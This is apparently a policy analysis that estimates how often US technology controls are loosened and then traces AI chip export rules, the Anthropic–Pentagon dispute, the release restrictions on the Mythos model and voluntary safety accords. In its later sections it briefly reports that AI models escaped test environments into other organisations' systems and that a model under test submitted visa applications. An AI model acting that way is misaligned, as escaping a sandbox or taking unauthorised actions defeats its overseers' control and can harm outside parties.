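- Federal control of air fares, 1938 to 1978: 40 years.
- Munitions rules for commercial satellites, 1999 to 2014: 15 years.
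- Government operation of the telephones, 1918 to 1919: 1 year.

Together they make four loosenings in 74 years of control, or 0.054 a year, which is 5.4 per cent.

To turn this into a forecast, suppose that the risk of loosening is constant, so that a control in its thirtieth year is no safer and no more vulnerable than one in its second. Call the yearly rate *r* and divide each year into *n* short slices. The chance that the control survives one slice is 1 − *r*/*n*. Over *t* years it must survive *nt* slices, and the chance of that is (1 − *r*/*n*) multiplied by itself *nt* times. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−*rt*). The chance that the control loosens within *t* years is therefore:

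1 − exp(−rate × years)

At a rate of 0.054 a year, the chance of loosening within five years is 1 − exp(−0.054 × 5), or about 24 per cent. Multiplying 5.4 per cent by five would give 27 per cent, which is too high because a control that ends in the first year can't end again in the third.

Nuclear secrecy, which Congress wrote into law in 1946 and has never lifted, adds 80 years without any loosening, and those years are evidence too. Under a constant rate *r*, a control that ended after *d* years contributes a factor of *r* × exp(−*rd*) to the probability of the whole record, and one still in force after *d* years contributes exp(−*rd*). For the four lifted controls the product is *r*⁴ × exp(−74*r*), which is largest when *r* is 4/74. With nuclear secrecy it becomes *r*⁴ × exp(−154*r*), which is largest when *r* is 4/154. Adding this one case lowers the estimated rate to 2.6 per cent a year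 and halves the forecast over five years, to about 12 per cent.

### Selection bias

The four lifted controls are on the list because the government lifted them, so all four were bound to have an end date. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, shows how choosing cases by their outcome can mislead. Many scholars had studied five fast-growing economies (Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico), found that all five repressed or co-opted organised labour, and concluded that doing so helped growth. Geddes scored a much larger set of developing countries and found almost no relationship. Choosing countries by region could mislead too. Within East Asia, repression seemed to explain more than half of the variation in growth, but East Asian economies had grown unusually fast on average, so choosing the region was much like choosing countries for their fast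 growth.

Adding nuclear secrecy only partly solves the problem, because it was chosen for having lasted. The right method is to list controls before knowing what happened to them and follow each one, including those that vanished quickly. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, explains how much this matters for federal agencies. Herbert Kaufman's 1976 study of 421 agencies found that only 27 had closed, but its sample left out any agency created after 1923 and closed before 1973.

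Lewis instead listed 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had closed by the end of 1997. That is 59 per cent, although the article gives the figure as 62. Together the agencies existed for 6,550 years, so they closed at a rate of 3.8 per cent a year, or about 17 per cent over five years.

This figure falls between the two calculated above, which is mildly reassuring, but controls probably end less often than agencies do. Lewis notes that when Congress closes an agency, it usually moves the functions elsewhere, as it did in the 1990s when the Surface Transportation Board took over the remaining work of the Interstate Commerce Commission.

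A list that included every emergency power would show a much higher rate of reversal, since the United States scrapped most of its 5,000 First World War boards and committees within about two years of the armistice. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, point out that nobody can assess selection bias without first deciding which cases belong in the comparison.

### Few cases, changing risks and shared causes

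Four lifted controls are too few to estimate a rate precisely. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 14 per cent a year, or a 7 to 50 per cent chance that a control is lifted within five years. Including nuclear secrecy lowers the five-year range to about 4 to 28 per cent.

In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) offer a formula that allows for uncertainty about the rate. If *S* events occurred in *T* years, the chance of none in the next *t* years is (1 + *t*/*T*) raised to the power −*S*, or −(*S* + 1) if the forecaster fixed the observation period in advance. The formula gives 23 or 28 per cent for the four lifted controls, and 12 or 15 per cent when nuclear secrecy is included. The choice of formula therefore matters much less than the choice of cases. They also warn that their rule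 does poorly when there are good reasons to expect a long wait and the record is still short.

The constant-rate assumption is doubtful too. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, used the same data on agencies and found that the risk of closure peaks about five years after an agency begins work and then declines. They argue that because closing an agency is costly, politicians wait until they have learned how it performs. LegBranch's *The Likelihood of "Repealing Health Care"* (2010) reports a similar pattern for landmark American laws, whose risk of repeal rises for about ten years before it falls. If controls on technology behave the same way, a single average rate overstates the chance of ending an old control such as nuclear secrecy and understates it for one that has been in force for five or ten years.

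Governments also tend to loosen controls in clusters. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) collected major repeals by Congress over more than 130 years and found that they spike when the majority party is united and when it has just returned to power after a long absence. Lewis likewise found that agencies are more likely to close when their opponents gain power.

Six of the 11 "fallen" entries in the table date mainly from 1978 to 2000, when presidents and legislators from both parties favoured deregulation, so they are partly one event counted in several industries. This affects the base rate less, because only one of its four loosenings, air fares, belongs to that period. However, all four took place under one country's laws and courts.

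An average rate of deregulation can mislead about any particular period, because some periods favour deregulation more than others. Suppose the chance of loosening is 4 per cent in three out of every four five-year periods and 36 per cent in the other. The average is 12 per cent, which is three times the actual chance in most periods and a third of it in the rest.

### What counts as one control

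The start and end dates are partly a matter of choice. The end of the satellite rules could be dated to January 2013, when Congress let the president change them, to May 2014, when the Office of Space Commerce announced the new rules, or to November 2014, when most satellites moved. The start of nuclear secrecy could be dated to before 1946, because the act of that year continued the wartime bomb project's rigid controls, as FAS's *Security Classification of Information* explains. These choices change the totals by only a few years.

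A bigger problem is that the 12 per cent figure rests on two standards. It counts the satellite change as a loosening, although many satellites still need a Commerce Department licence. By that standard, nuclear secrecy also loosened within nine years, because the Atomic Energy Commission had released most of its reactor literature by 1955. If only a complete end to controls counts, both nuclear secrecy and export licensing for satellites have survived, the latter 27 years after the 1999 rules took effect.

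| Controls counted | Events | Years | Rate a year | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four lifted controls | 4 | 74 | 5.4% | 24% |
| The four without the telephone takeover | 3 | 73 | 4.1% | 19% |
| The four and nuclear secrecy, mixed standards | 4 | 154 | 2.6% | 12% |
| The four and nuclear secrecy, any large loosening | 5 | 83 | 6.0% | 26% |
| The four and nuclear secrecy, complete endings only | 3 | 166 | 1.8% | 9% |
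| The four, nuclear secrecy, nuclear weapons ownership and foreign airline ownership limits | 4 | 334 | 1.2% | 6% |
| Federal agencies in Lewis | 251 | 6,550 | 3.8% | 17% |

The telephone takeover accounts for one year of control in the count but a quarter of the loosenings. Unlike most controls on strategic technologies, it also had an expiry date from the start. Including two other long-lived controls, federal ownership of nuclear weapons since 1946 and the limits on foreign ownership of airlines since 1926, cuts the forecast to 6 per cent, and adding more such controls would cut it further.

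Applying one standard to the same five controls gives a control about a 26 per cent chance of loosening substantially over five years and about a 9 per cent chance of ending. The estimate therefore depends more on whether the question is about loosening or ending than on any refinement of the formula.

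## Export rules on AI chips and model weights

Since October 2022 the American government has tightened and loosened its limits on AI chip exports several times but has never ended the underlying licence requirement. Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, kept producing chips that fell just below the technical threshold, so officials had to keep redrawing it, as they had with the computer-speed limits of the 1990s. The government also tried to license the export of AI models themselves, but abandoned the rule two days before most companies had to comply.

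### Where the 2022 rules drew the line

Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips that work together for weeks or months. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, the successor to the Bureau of Export Administration, began requiring a licence to export the most powerful of these chips to China. It reviewed applications with a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse them.

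The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of calculations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Multiplying by the number of bits keeps a chip from scoring higher by working with less precise numbers.

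A chip fell under the 2022 rule only if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed the connection to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the altered chips in China without a licence. One of them, the H800, calculated as fast as the H100.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by dropping the connection test. A chip now needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had high performance per square millimetre. The second condition was meant to stop buyers from assembling the same power out of many small chips. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, scored 2,368, just under the 2,400 mark above which exporters had to notify the government. But it could read its memory faster than an H100, which is useful for running trained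 models.

| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Position of Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Licence needed since 2022, normally refused at first |
| H800 | 15,800 | Free to buy until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | Free to buy until April 2025, then by licence |
| H200 | 15,800 | Licence normally refused until January 2026, then case by case |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 40,000 | Licence normally refused |

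The 2022 rules also covered the machines that make chips. They required a licence to supply Chinese factories that produced logic chips of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or finer, or the more advanced kinds of memory, and Americans needed permission to help such factories at all. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) added more manufacturing equipment, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, and certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology. In January 2025 the Bureau gave foundries, which make chips designed by other companies, new duties to check what they were making and for whom. The Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) presents these duties as help with compliance, but they also made foundries responsible for spotting customers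 who misdescribed a chip.

### The Diffusion Framework

As its last major step, the Biden administration extended chip licensing to the whole world in January 2025. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion sorted countries into three tiers. Buyers in 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, faced few limits. China, Russia and about twenty other countries, nearly all under an American arms embargo, remained cut off. Most countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland, fell in between, and each had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP per chip. Small orders did not count towards the cap, and data-centre operators that met American security standards could exceed it.

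The framework also contained the first American export control on model weights. According to the official summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the control covered certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations in training. A developer with 30,000 H100 chips would need about 96 days to reach it if each chip achieved 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its maximum.

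Anyone could still publish weights for download. The control also exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight model, since restricting their weights would achieve little when foreign users could download better ones. Foreign availability was therefore part of the rule from the start, and the control would have covered fewer closed models as open-weight models improved.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the framework. Chip makers and allied governments protested, and on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework and would replace it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) explains that the rule still remained legally in effect, because Commerce had issued only a press release without taking the steps needed to repeal a regulation. GAO also concluded that the decision not to enforce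 was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

The Bureau repealed the framework on 19 November 2026, in a rule stating that the framework "has never been enforced". The control on model weights had therefore existed for 22 months without restricting anyone. *Morrison Foerster's BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the same rule kept some parts of the framework, including the worldwide reach of the controls on chips that foreign companies make with American technology.

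Older rules had stayed in force throughout. Since November 2023, a company headquartered in China has needed a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world, for instance at a data centre in Malaysia. The Bureau confirmed in May 2026 that this rule still applied, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

All these rules rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the president, acting mainly through Commerce, list items and require licences for them. The Act exempts export rules from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and consider comments, so the Bureau can issue a rule that takes effect the same day. It also excludes most of the judicial review that other regulations face. These features make it equally easy to tighten controls or drop them.

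### Nvidia's sales to China

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. By August it had agreed to let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of their reduced-performance chips in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, objected that export controls "aren't bargaining chips" (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

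That autumn, the United States put off a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to companies majority-owned by firms on its blacklists. The delay was part of a trade truce in which China eased its own limits on rare-earth exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the rule for a year without repealing it.

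In December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 per cent. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang told House committees a year later that Trump had first asked for 50 per cent and Huang had countered with 15. Huang also said Nvidia had never before paid the government a share of its revenue, which suggests the 15 per cent arrangement brought in little or nothing.

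The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January and replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders and that total shipments of the product to China will not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. The buyer must screen its remote users, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.

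The testing requirement lets the government collect its share as an import duty. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for testing before they can go to China, and that January the president imposed a 25 per cent tariff on such imports. This avoids two legal obstacles, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 act forbids fees for processing licence applications.

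The change loosened the limit by more than was needed to keep pace with better chips. In early 2024 the H20, the best chip Nvidia could freely sell in China, had about 15 per cent of the H100's score. The H200 has 25 to 40 per cent of the score of a Blackwell chip, depending on the version.

The number of chips licensed then far exceeded the number delivered. By November 2026 Commerce had licensed nearly 580,000 H200s for Chinese companies, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026). That is almost twelve times as many comparable chips as the Diffusion Framework's basic cap would have allowed India or Poland. Under the 50 per cent limit, Nvidia would have to sell at least 1.16 million H200s for American use to deliver all of them to China.

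Few of the licensed H200 chips have reached China. In July a Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August, Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, together about 3 per cent of the licensed total. Nvidia's H200 sales to China made up less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue that quarter, and the company wrote off $400 million of excess stock.

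Much of the delay came from Beijing. Chinese officials first blocked imports of the H200, then approved them case by case while encouraging companies to buy domestic chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that companies had to keep most of their American-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland. Counting American licences would therefore greatly overstate how far Chinese access has grown, and counting shipments would understate how far the American rule has loosened.

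### Remote access and the defence bill

The November 2026 rule that repealed the Diffusion Framework also added controls. Chinese companies that could not import advanced chips could still rent time on them in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will supply significant computing power to companies from China or other countries under an arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s. Data centres already providing this service had 90 days to obtain a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

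The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials feared that buyers there would pass them on. American companies operating in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The rule is much narrower than the Diffusion Framework's worldwide licensing but, unlike the framework, it took effect.

The rule followed spying allegations connected with Nvidia, and Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal. The timing resembles Higgs's model, but the scandal probably sped up existing plans. Lawmakers had moved three chip measures into the annual defence bill in July, months before the scandal (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

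The most important of the three bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The others are the Chip Security Act, whose original version would require exported chips to be able to confirm their location, and the MATCH Act, which concerns allied suppliers of chipmaking equipment. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the three in the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Neither chamber had yet voted on the final defence bill, but Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

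Commerce already refuses to license Blackwell chips for China, so a statutory ban would change little at first. It would mainly stop the president from lifting the restriction in a deal, as he did with the H200. The 1998 law on satellite exports limited presidents in the same way for about 15 years. The chip ban would have an end date, and extending it would take a new vote. If it lapsed, Commerce could still refuse licences under the 2018 act.

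### China's draft controls

China has begun to limit exports of its own AI technology. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions to a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires permission. In 2020 they used the same catalogue to gain a say over any sale of TikTok's recommendation algorithm. According to the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), 23 of the 40 are AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data and from AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. It would also ban exports of some methods of designing AI chips.

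The draft distinguishes handing over a technology from offering a service that uses it. Installing a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad would need permission, but letting the customer use it through a website or programming interface would not. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports. Weights that Chinese companies have already published would therefore stay available. A new open-weight model containing restricted technology might still need approval before its first release, the only point at which a government can stop it from spreading.

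Both governments therefore planned lighter rules for open models than for closed ones. In the United States, limits on publishing weights would have risked the same free-speech challenge that the limits on encryption code faced. China has a commercial reason, because its companies win foreign users by giving away weights.

China's commerce ministry presents the revision as routine and aimed at no country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The list is still a draft, but companies have had to register exports of some of the technologies in advance since the day it appeared, EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports. It is too early to tell whether the controls will last, but they weigh against the view that the United States alone explains the growth in AI controls.

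### Which rules fell and which powers stayed

The H200 decision refutes the strong version of the ratchet hypothesis, since the government relaxed a control on a technology it still considered strategic. The repeal of the Diffusion Framework is weaker evidence because the framework's main duties never took effect. Counting the repeal as a loosening would equate dropping an untested rule with ending the Civil Aeronautics Board's 40-year control of fares.

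The net version of the ratchet hypothesis fits so far. Before the autumn of 2022, Nvidia could sell its best chips to most Chinese companies without a licence. That gives a baseline, and control remains far above it. But neither the US nor the Chinese government regards the rivalry as over, so the relaxations of 2025 and 2026 are better understood as bargaining during an emergency than as retrenchment after one.

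The reserve-power version has the strongest support. Every relaxation left the 2018 act intact, and Commerce used the act in November 2026 to impose new licence requirements within days of announcing them. The government also kept its power over models after removing model weights from the control list. In June 2026, an order restricted foreign access to two models from the AI developer Anthropic (Woodward and Rogoyski).

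A control that the government relaxes in return for money is harder to classify. Export limits on the H200 have loosened, because applications that officials would once have refused now have a fair chance of approval. But Nvidia still needs permission for every sale, and it now also pays the government a quarter of the price. The payment gives officials a reason to approve more sales, which works against the control's security purpose. It also gives them a reason to keep the licence requirement, because without it they would have little to charge for.

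The H200 change therefore partly loosens export limits but adds a new form of financial control. It is less secure than the 2000 loosening of encryption exports, which followed years of pressure from industry and the courts and gave the government no income to protect. A president could reverse the H200 policy as quickly as Trump adopted it, and Nvidia has little reason to challenge the terms in court because it needs the government's approval for its next sale.

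## Federal power over AI companies and model releases

Besides restricting which foreign buyers may have a chip or a model, the federal government has tried since 2023 to influence what American AI developers disclose, what they let the military do with their models and when they release them. Congress passed no law on frontier models in that time, so nearly every step relied on an older statute, a contract or an informal request. This let presidents and departments act quickly, and they undid several of their own measures just as quickly.

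### The reporting duty of 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it instructed federal agencies, and AGORA, an online collection of AI policies, classifies it as applying mainly to the government in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. One section, however, required any developer that trained or planned to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the protection of the weights and the results of its safety tests.

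For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower. Companies also had to report any computing cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, which would take about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Companies did not need permission for any of this, and one that had filed its report could release the model the same day.

The duty was based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 Korean War law that lets the president direct industry to meet defence needs and collect information about it. Republican critics objected that Congress had not written the act to supervise software in peacetime. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it never finished the rule. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

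The reporting duty lasted less than 15 months. This kind of control went from nothing to a modest requirement and back to nothing, which contradicts both the strong and the net versions of the ratchet hypothesis. But Trump's revocation did not change the underlying statute, and 13 months later the Defense Department threatened to use it against a single company.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and fire on targets without a human decision. Early in 2026 the department asked its AI suppliers to allow any lawful use of their models.

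Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, he would cancel the contract, declare the company a "supply chain risk", or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply the model on the department's terms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the last two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

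Presidents have regularly used the act to put government orders ahead of private ones. Ordering a company to remove restrictions from its product goes further, and no court has decided whether the act allows it. The government never carried out its threat to do so. When Anthropic refused, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth applied the supply chain label, which lets the department keep a company's products out of its systems and out of its contractors' work for it. Anthropic was the first American company to receive the label, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic.

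Anthropic sued in March in two courts, because the department had relied on two different statutes. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco suspended one of the two designations and Trump's instruction to the agencies, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public statements. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The two sides were still in court in July.

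Any customer may refuse a supplier's terms, so cancelling the contract would have been ordinary purchasing. The supply chain label is different because it also affects what other companies may buy. On 5 June a national security directive extended the condition Anthropic had resisted to all AI suppliers, telling agencies to end contracts with companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Chatham House reports that some policy experts saw the directive as a response to the dispute with Anthropic.

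The government kept relying on the company, however. While the lawsuits continued, Anthropic engineers reportedly helped the National Security Agency (NSA) use the company's newest model in cyber operations against adversaries.

### The June order

That model was Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. It was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic limited access to selected companies and agencies so that they could repair their own systems before anyone else had a comparable tool. The announcement prompted work on a new executive order.

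Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May but held off because he was concerned that it would harm American competitiveness, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The draft reportedly asked developers to give the government 90 days of access to a new model. After lobbying, Trump signed a version on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, that asked for up to 30 days. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) called the shorter period a "minor win for the tech industry" because the rest of the order was much the same.

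*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to build classified tests of how well a model can attack computer systems. The director of the NSA would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could ask whether its model qualified, give the government access and help officials choose "trusted partners" who would receive the model early.

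The 30 days run before the release to those partners, although some summaries describe them as a wait before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, the government could have it from 2 August, 60 days before the public. The order sets no length for the partners' early access, so the total delay depends on what the developer and officials agree.

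Under section 3(c), nothing in the order authorizes mandatory licensing or advance approval of new AI models, expressly including frontier models. A company could ignore the whole process without violating the order.

### The twelfth of June and after

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic describes as having stronger safeguards. The directive barred anyone who was not a US national from using either model. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies and foreign organisations that were using Mythos to defend their networks. The European Union had obtained an offer of access only days earlier, after weeks of negotiation.

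Like the deemed-export rules, the export-control directive applied to foreigners inside the United States. An online service seldom knows its customers' nationality, so it is hard to exclude foreigners without excluding everyone. In response to the directive, Anthropic suspended both models for all users worldwide on 13 June, including those in the United States.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to a small group of large companies and agencies, all of them American. OpenAI introduced its GPT-5.6 models the same day. It had shown officials its plans beforehand and, at their request, began with a limited preview for partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly called this "bad news", because the company had planned an open launch.

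Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the department's directive in a letter on 30 June. Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 did not return to the public, and Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to international partners. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6.

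The formal ban on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, and OpenAI's approval came 12 days after its preview began. Both periods were much shorter than the roughly 15 years that the stricter satellite export rules lasted. But the government can still act again, because the 2018 export law lets Commerce impose a licence requirement without notice. Anthropic also continued to consult officials about Mythos after the directive ended, which suggests that the episode changed the company's behaviour as well as its legal obligations.

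### The unpublished framework

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August. It was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to the document or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Several senators had written to the administration for information.

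Adam Conner also wrote the fullest case against the arrangement, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal research institute. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system but argues that together they did. The government sets the standard a model must meet, influences who gets early access and, as with GPT-5.6, decides when the public may have it. In his view, the June directive made the framework voluntary in name only, because every developer had seen what could happen to a company that displeased the administration.

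Conner's second objection is that the lack of published rules allows favouritism. A president could give one party's campaign organisation early access to a model and deny it to the other, or hold back one company's model while clearing a rival's. Conner has no evidence that either has happened, but the concern is harder to dismiss because the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court when it restricted the company's models. He also notes that Biden's requirements were small by comparison. The 2023 order contained only two main sets of rules for AI and cloud companies.

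The administration responds that developers take part by choice. The June order explicitly rules out licensing, and Trump has repeatedly argued that AI companies should police themselves. This argument has some merit. A true licensing system, like the one for nuclear reactors, requires a company to apply, lets an official refuse and punishes anyone who goes ahead without approval. In the summer of 2026, no law required AI developers to apply. Officials could stop a release only indirectly, through export controls, and OpenAI agreed to its delay.

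But OpenAI agreed two weeks after Commerce had shown that it could shut down a competitor's product worldwide in a day. No one can know whether the company would have agreed otherwise. The government has probably gained an effective power to delay releases, though it has no licensing law. Developers have less certainty than they would under a licensing statute, which normally gives applicants criteria, a deadline and an appeal. The power is also easier to lose, because a new president could abandon it without asking Congress, as Trump abandoned Biden's reporting duty.

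The case for checking models before release is separate from how the administration did it. Mythos could help an attacker break into software that millions of people rely on, and a developer can't undo what users have already done with a model. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done the same.

Incidents over the summer strengthened the argument. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents. On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for mandatory, independent testing before companies deploy models, including for internal use. They argued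 that the voluntary system was too weak because it covered only what the companies allowed.

Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, doubts that the June method achieved much security. A check just before release does nothing to slow development, and excluding foreigners also shuts out allied safety researchers and defenders who could help find a model's dangers. The institute's stronger criticism is that the reversals left companies and allies unable to predict the next rule. Defenders of release checks can accept most of this, because it concerns how to run the checks.

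### The September accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. The same day he ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

The accord calls for four layers of checks on companies that train and deploy frontier models (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether they break into systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes problems. An outside auditor assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all three. The design resembles the controls large companies use for their financial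 accounts.

The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text mentions that the measures might eventually belong in laws or regulations. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described the accord as "a start", whereas David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. Both readings fit the text, which neither commits the government to regulate nor prevents it from doing so.

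In early October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the task force would consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. A State Department spokesman said that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. The task force's first action, after this incident, was to tell companies to report such behaviour and correct it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

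The instruction partly revived the idea behind Biden's reporting duty. Biden's order, which rested on a statute, required companies to report every large training run but not to seek permission. The task force wanted reports of failures, and it stated no penalty when it warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Its members did not discuss new laws or rules. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, took on building a system for companies to give early warning of breaches and other problems.

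On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed the first dates for the accord. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to convene its board committee. The promises remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the first deadline by hiring an auditor and not receive the results until a year later.

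### Bills in Congress

Congress's debate over frontier AI has mostly been about state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an order to curb state AI laws without Congress. Later federal proposals have had to address whether they would replace state rules, and several have stalled over that question or over who should test models.

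In September 2026, Senators John Thune (the majority leader), Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would let the government block unsafe models, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. It would also override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays these details from a Reuters report based on Senate aides and others close to the talks. The senators had not published any text, and Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess.

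Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which *Politico* published in October. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill would arguably make it even harder for the government to stop a dangerous release. If so, a federal AI law could reduce federal control by replacing a loose executive power with a narrow statutory one. Hashim edits Transformer, a newsletter that favours stronger regulation. Anthropic's critics in the AI safety movement made similar complaints.

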